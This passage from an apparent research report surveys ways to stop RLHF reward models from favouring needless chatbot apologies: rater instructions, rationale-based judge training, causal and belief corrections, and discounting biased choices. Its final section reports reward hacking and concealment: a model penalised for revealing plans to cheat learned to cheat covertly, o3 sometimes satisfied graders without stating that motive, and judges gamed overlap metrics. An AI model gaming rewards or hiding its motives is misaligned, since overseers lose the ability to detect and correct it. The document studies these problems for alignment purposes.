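A developer who wanted to reward only deserved apologies could combine the more promising ideas roughly as follows:

> Use the checked answer provided to decide whether the chatbot made the mistake the user complains about. If it did, count an apology in the reply's favour. If it didn't, count an apology for that mistake against the reply, even if it is polite or would calm the user. Sympathy that admits no mistake, such as "I'm sorry this is frustrating", counts neither way. Use the separate scale to record how the reply would make the user feel. Don't choose a reply in order to teach the chatbot a habit. If you can't tell whether there was a mistake, say so.

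This would help a rater who didn't know the capital, and it gives Ben a place to record that an apology is soothing. The developer still has to check answers, and some checks won't settle the matter. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the Netherlands, the chatbot says Amsterdam, and the user objects that he meant the seat of government, The Hague. Raters may reasonably disagree about whether the chatbot was at fault. If they say they can't tell, and the developer discards those pairs, the reward model won't learn anything about the hardest cases.

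The instruction is also a rule, and the iVAIS project's members argue that nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule in advance. For example, a user might ask the chatbot to play a grovelling butler who apologises for everything. A literal-minded rater would mark down the needless apologies the user had asked for. The developer could add an exception for role-play, but would probably soon need others. He would also need separate instructions for modesty and candour, since the reasons for each are different.

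Even if every rater followed the instruction perfectly, a reward model that couldn't detect mistakes would still treat all apologies alike, and a policy might invent mistakes to apologise for.

Developers could test the instruction by randomly giving half of their raters the old guidelines and half the new ones, then showing everyone the same pairs of replies, some involving a real mistake and some not. If the instruction works, raters with the new guidelines will choose fewer needless apologies than the other raters and at least as many deserved ones. If they choose fewer of both, the instruction has only taught them to dislike apologies.

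## Can training correct for the rater's reasons?

Some raters will ignore even good instructions. Ben, for example, may keep choosing apologies because they calm users. Developers can try to correct for this in training by learning from raters' explanations, collecting more informative comparisons, or modelling raters' mistakes. Researchers have developed methods of all three kinds but haven't tested any of them on idealised raters.

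### Learning from reasons as well as verdicts

If every apology in the data is for a real mistake, Anna and Ben make the same choices but would explain them differently. Anna would write that the reply admits a mistake, and Ben would write that it will calm the user. Their explanations therefore contain information that their choices don't.

Wang and colleagues trained AI judges on the expert explanations behind their measure of rationale consistency. As in that measure, a second language model matches the judge's ranked reasons with the expert's. The judge then earns a reward for its reasons of

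AP = (1/n) Σ P(k) m(k)

Here n is the number of reasons the expert gave, m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge gives three. If the judge's first and third reasons match, it scores (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its second and third match, it scores about 0.29. The judge therefore scores higher when it lists the matching reasons first.

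The researchers then keep this reward if the verdict is right and set it to zero if it is wrong. A judge that picks the right reply for reasons the expert never gave also gets no reward. The judge generates several judgements of each pair, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

They compared two judges trained this way with two rewarded only for their verdicts. The smaller judge averaged 82.9% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for its verdict-only counterpart, and the larger averaged 84.6%, compared with 80.3%. Rationale consistency rose from 0.25 before training to 0.37, but on creative writing it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. A policy trained with the new judge scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

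*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team at Alibaba, treats good reasons as a bonus. The team found that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict, its explanation was flawed 26% of the time. In one illustration, a judge correctly prefers one of two answers about the French Revolution, but praises its structure and calls both answers factually correct. A human had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

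Their judge earns

- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict
- 1 + λ for a right verdict whose main points overlap enough with the human's, where λ is at most 1

A lucky guess therefore still earns at least half the maximum. The overlap measure penalises extra points as well as missing ones, because judges tended to game a measure that counted only how many of the human's points they covered.

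Few datasets include written reasons, so the team trained another network to predict the bonus for pairs without reasons. They had to keep retraining it because its accuracy fell as the judge's explanations changed. Giving the bonus only where human reasons existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

The gains were modest. The smaller judge averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The team's table gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven results beside it average 63.4%.) Four AI judges preferred the replies of a policy trained with this judge 52% of the time, and those of a policy trained with a verdict-only judge 39% of the time.

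Both methods teach the judge to copy the rater's reasons, good or bad. A judge trained on Ben's explanations would earn the full reward for writing that an apology will calm the user. Developers can read that explanation before they train on it, but deleting it wouldn't be enough. The judge would still have to choose the apology to earn any reward, and would learn to give some other reason for it. Developers would also have to discard or change Ben's verdict. If Ben knows that they do this, he may start writing more respectable reasons.

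Anna's explanations are more promising because they direct the judge to check for a mistake. But neither team ran a crossed test of whether a judge's verdicts depend on the reasons it writes.

### Separating the trait from its grounds

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the problem as one of cause and effect. They ask what the rater would have chosen if the reply had been different in one respect, for example if it had contained no apology. Each rater usually sees only one version, so developers have to infer the answer from other comparisons. Four assumptions together allow this:

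- The recorded choice is the one the rater would make whenever she saw those replies.
- Nothing hidden influences both the texts a rater sees and her preferences.
- The features that the developers consider, such as fault and apology, include everything that affects her choice.
- Every combination of those features has some chance of occurring.

Developers can then estimate the premium for an apology separately for conversations with and without a fault.

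The second assumption easily fails when raters write their own prompts. What a rater wants from the chatbot can then affect both her prompt and her verdict, which makes it a confounder. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about obscure topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. Similarly, people who like deferential chatbots may also dispute correct answers most often. A reward model would then learn about needless apologies mainly from people who enjoy them. Assigning conversations to raters at random would prevent this.

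The fourth assumption fails if the data contain no needless apologies, since no method can then separate the effect of an apology from the effect of admitting a fault. Even without such a complete gap, a strong correlation leaves few informative examples. Suppose raters care about two qualities, and the differences between replies on these qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of pairs in which each reply is better on one quality is

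½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

Only these pairs show how raters weigh one quality against the other. They make up 50% of the data when ρ is 0, 14% when it is 0.9, and none when it is 1.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested how much a better design could help. They used Anthropic's comparisons, with some synthetic labels, and had some simulated raters judge helpfulness and the others harmlessness. They varied how often raters saw prompts that matched their objective, then tested how well the reward model predicted their choices on prompts that didn't match.

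| Training prompts that match the rater's objective | Accuracy with the objective as an extra input | Accuracy with a separate score for each objective | Accuracy with separate scores and adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the rater's objective from the reward model's internal summary of the text, and the reward model learns to make that prediction harder. This discourages the reward model from relying on the type of prompt. Adversarial training helped when 10% of the prompts didn't match the rater's objective, but when all of them matched, every design did little better than chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend generating pairs of replies that differ in a single feature, and asking raters for short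 explanations.

These methods stop a reward model from misrepresenting what raters respond to, but they don't improve the raters' reasons. Ben likes needless apologies, and they do affect his choices, so a more accurate estimate of that effect will reproduce his preference more faithfully. Separate scores could help if developers knew which raters were judging fault and which were judging comfort, because they could then train the policy only on the score for fault.

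### Correcting what the rater believed

If Anna wrongly thinks that Edinburgh is the capital of the UK, her approval of an apology for saying London will teach the reward model that she likes needless apologies. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting her approval to what she believed had happened. In their theory, ε(ω) is how strongly she believes a feature ω is present, λ(ω) is how strongly it is really present, and R(ω) is how much she values it:

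her score = Σ ε(ω) R(ω)

corrected score = Σ λ(ω) R(ω)

Developers who know Anna's beliefs can work out R from her scores and then apply it to the real features. In the London conversation, she gives +1 to an apology she believes is deserved, so her value for deserved apologies is +1. In another conversation, she knows that the chatbot was right about Paris and gives its needless apology −1, so her value for needless apologies is −1. The London apology was actually needless too, so its corrected score is −1.

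Lang and Forré prove that the correction has only one answer if the features of every possible reply are a weighted sum of features the rater believed she saw in the replies she scored. In one of their examples, a rater overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code and never notices one anywhere else. A reward function that favours security flaws then fits her scores perfectly. Adding one piece of code in which she does spot a flaw solves the problem, even though she still misses the first one.

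Knowing what the rater believes is harder. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need her exact list of features if they have a richer description from which a linear formula can recover hers. They suggest taking this description from the internal activity of a very capable language model. To imitate the rater's blind spots, developers could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments.

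The method can correct a rater's false beliefs but not an instrumental motive, because it targets the rater's values. Ben has no false beliefs about the capital, and he values both kinds of apology at +1, so the correction changes nothing. Developers could adapt the method by listing "calms the user" as a separate feature, estimating how much Ben values it, and setting that value to zero. To make the estimate, they would need conversations in which apologies fail to calm anyone. They would also be overruling values that the theory tries to recover.

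### Discounting suspect choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, don't try to work out what the rater believed. They only estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced her choice. They start from a more general version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β [ r(A) − r(B) ] )

Here β measures the rater's rationality. If β is 0, she picks at random, and as it grows she picks the higher-scoring reply more reliably. Developers normally give every choice the same β. Horter and colleagues instead have an AI judge estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a bias, and set

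β = σ( k (θ − D) )

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses weight, and k sets how abruptly the weight drops. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02. Because β can't fall below 0, a suspect choice never counts as a vote for the other reply.

The researchers tested this on questions that tend to produce reasoning errors but have known right answers. In a famous example, most people who read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The training labels came from simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times as often as the right one. On 2,900 test questions, the original model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. A policy trained with β fixed at 1 did so 1.8% of the time, and one trained with a varying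 β did so 67.6% of the time.

The results depended heavily on how well the AI judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on each of the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised over 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four types where it did little better than guessing. The researchers also needed about 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its estimates.

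A developer might try the same method on Ben, who chooses needless apologies in 73% of pairs. Suppose the AI judge gives those choices a D of 0.9 and his choices of the plain reply a D of 0.1, with k and θ as above. The fitted reward model would then score a needless apology about 3.7 points below a plain reply, whereas even Anna puts it only one point lower. Ben's choices of the apology get almost no weight, so the reward model learns mainly from the other 27%. The method gets the right result by treating choices Ben made by chance as his considered opinion. If he chose the apology every time, the reward model would still favour the apology, because there would be no choices of the plain reply to learn from.

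The table compares how much extra reward a reward model would learn to give a needless apology when trained on each of three raters, who all choose the apology 73% of the time. It assumes that the developers know about Anna's false belief and that the AI judge flags every choice of the apology.

| Why the rater chooses it | No correction | Correcting for beliefs | Discounting suspect choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
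| Anna thinks London isn't the capital | +1 | −1 | −3.7 |
| Ben wants to calm the user | +1 | +1 | −3.7 |
| A third rater wants to teach the chatbot modesty | +1 | +1 | −3.7 |

Discounting treats all three raters alike because the AI judge is given their choices but not their reasons. The judge would have to detect needless apologies by itself, and if it could, developers could use it to correct the labels instead. In conversations with a real mistake, the third rater and Anna both favour the apology, so the judge couldn't identify the third rater from her choices there.

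Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism. They defend this by saying they do it only where long-running psychological research shows that people reason badly. This defence is much weaker for a preference for soothing apologies, which may only be a matter of taste.

### Scoring the policy's own motives

Many policies now write out their reasoning before they reply, so developers could also score the stated motives. Suppose a chatbot makes a mistake, writes in its reasoning that the user is annoyed and that an apology will earn a good rating, and then apologises properly. The reply deserves a high score even though the motive doesn't seem to.

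The iVAIS project's members would lower the score for approval-seeking, because they regard it as a defect of character. If the score depended only on the reply, a sincere apology and a calculated one would earn the same score, so training would not favour sincerity.

By contrast, OpenAI's automated graders don't see the policy's chain of thought (its written reasoning) during reinforcement learning, according to the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The usual argument for hiding it is that a policy penalised for a motive in its reasoning can avoid the penalty either by losing the motive or by no longer writing it down, and the grader can't tell which has happened. If the policy only stops writing it down, the developers also lose a good way of noticing the motive.

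The project's members have partly anticipated this objection. After their check for hidden aims, the policy would revise its reply and earn a score for the revised behaviour, not for declaring that its motives are virtuous. They also expect pretence to be harder to maintain than virtue, because a pretender has to work out both what a virtuous agent would do and when it can safely do something else. This may be true of elaborate deception, but leaving one sentence out of the reasoning seems easy, and the project has published no test of the claim.

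The most direct evidence supports OpenAI's practice. In 2025 Baker, Huizinga and other researchers at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. A small amount of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more training it learned to cheat without revealing its intention.

The results for AI judges are a milder warning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons, but rewarding reasons and verdicts together improved both. The experts' reasons were also about the replies, so anyone could check whether an advert had left out the product's name. A grader could similarly check a policy's statement that it had given the wrong capital, but it has no comparable way to check a statement about why the policy is apologising.

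A policy's reasoning can leave out its motives even when graders don't see it. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, o3 sometimes acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning that motive. Developers can look for the motive in behaviour by giving the policy pairs of situations that differ only in whether an apology would earn approval. They could then penalise the policy if it apologises only in the situation where approval is available, without grading its reasoning. A capable policy might still learn to recognise such pairs as tests.
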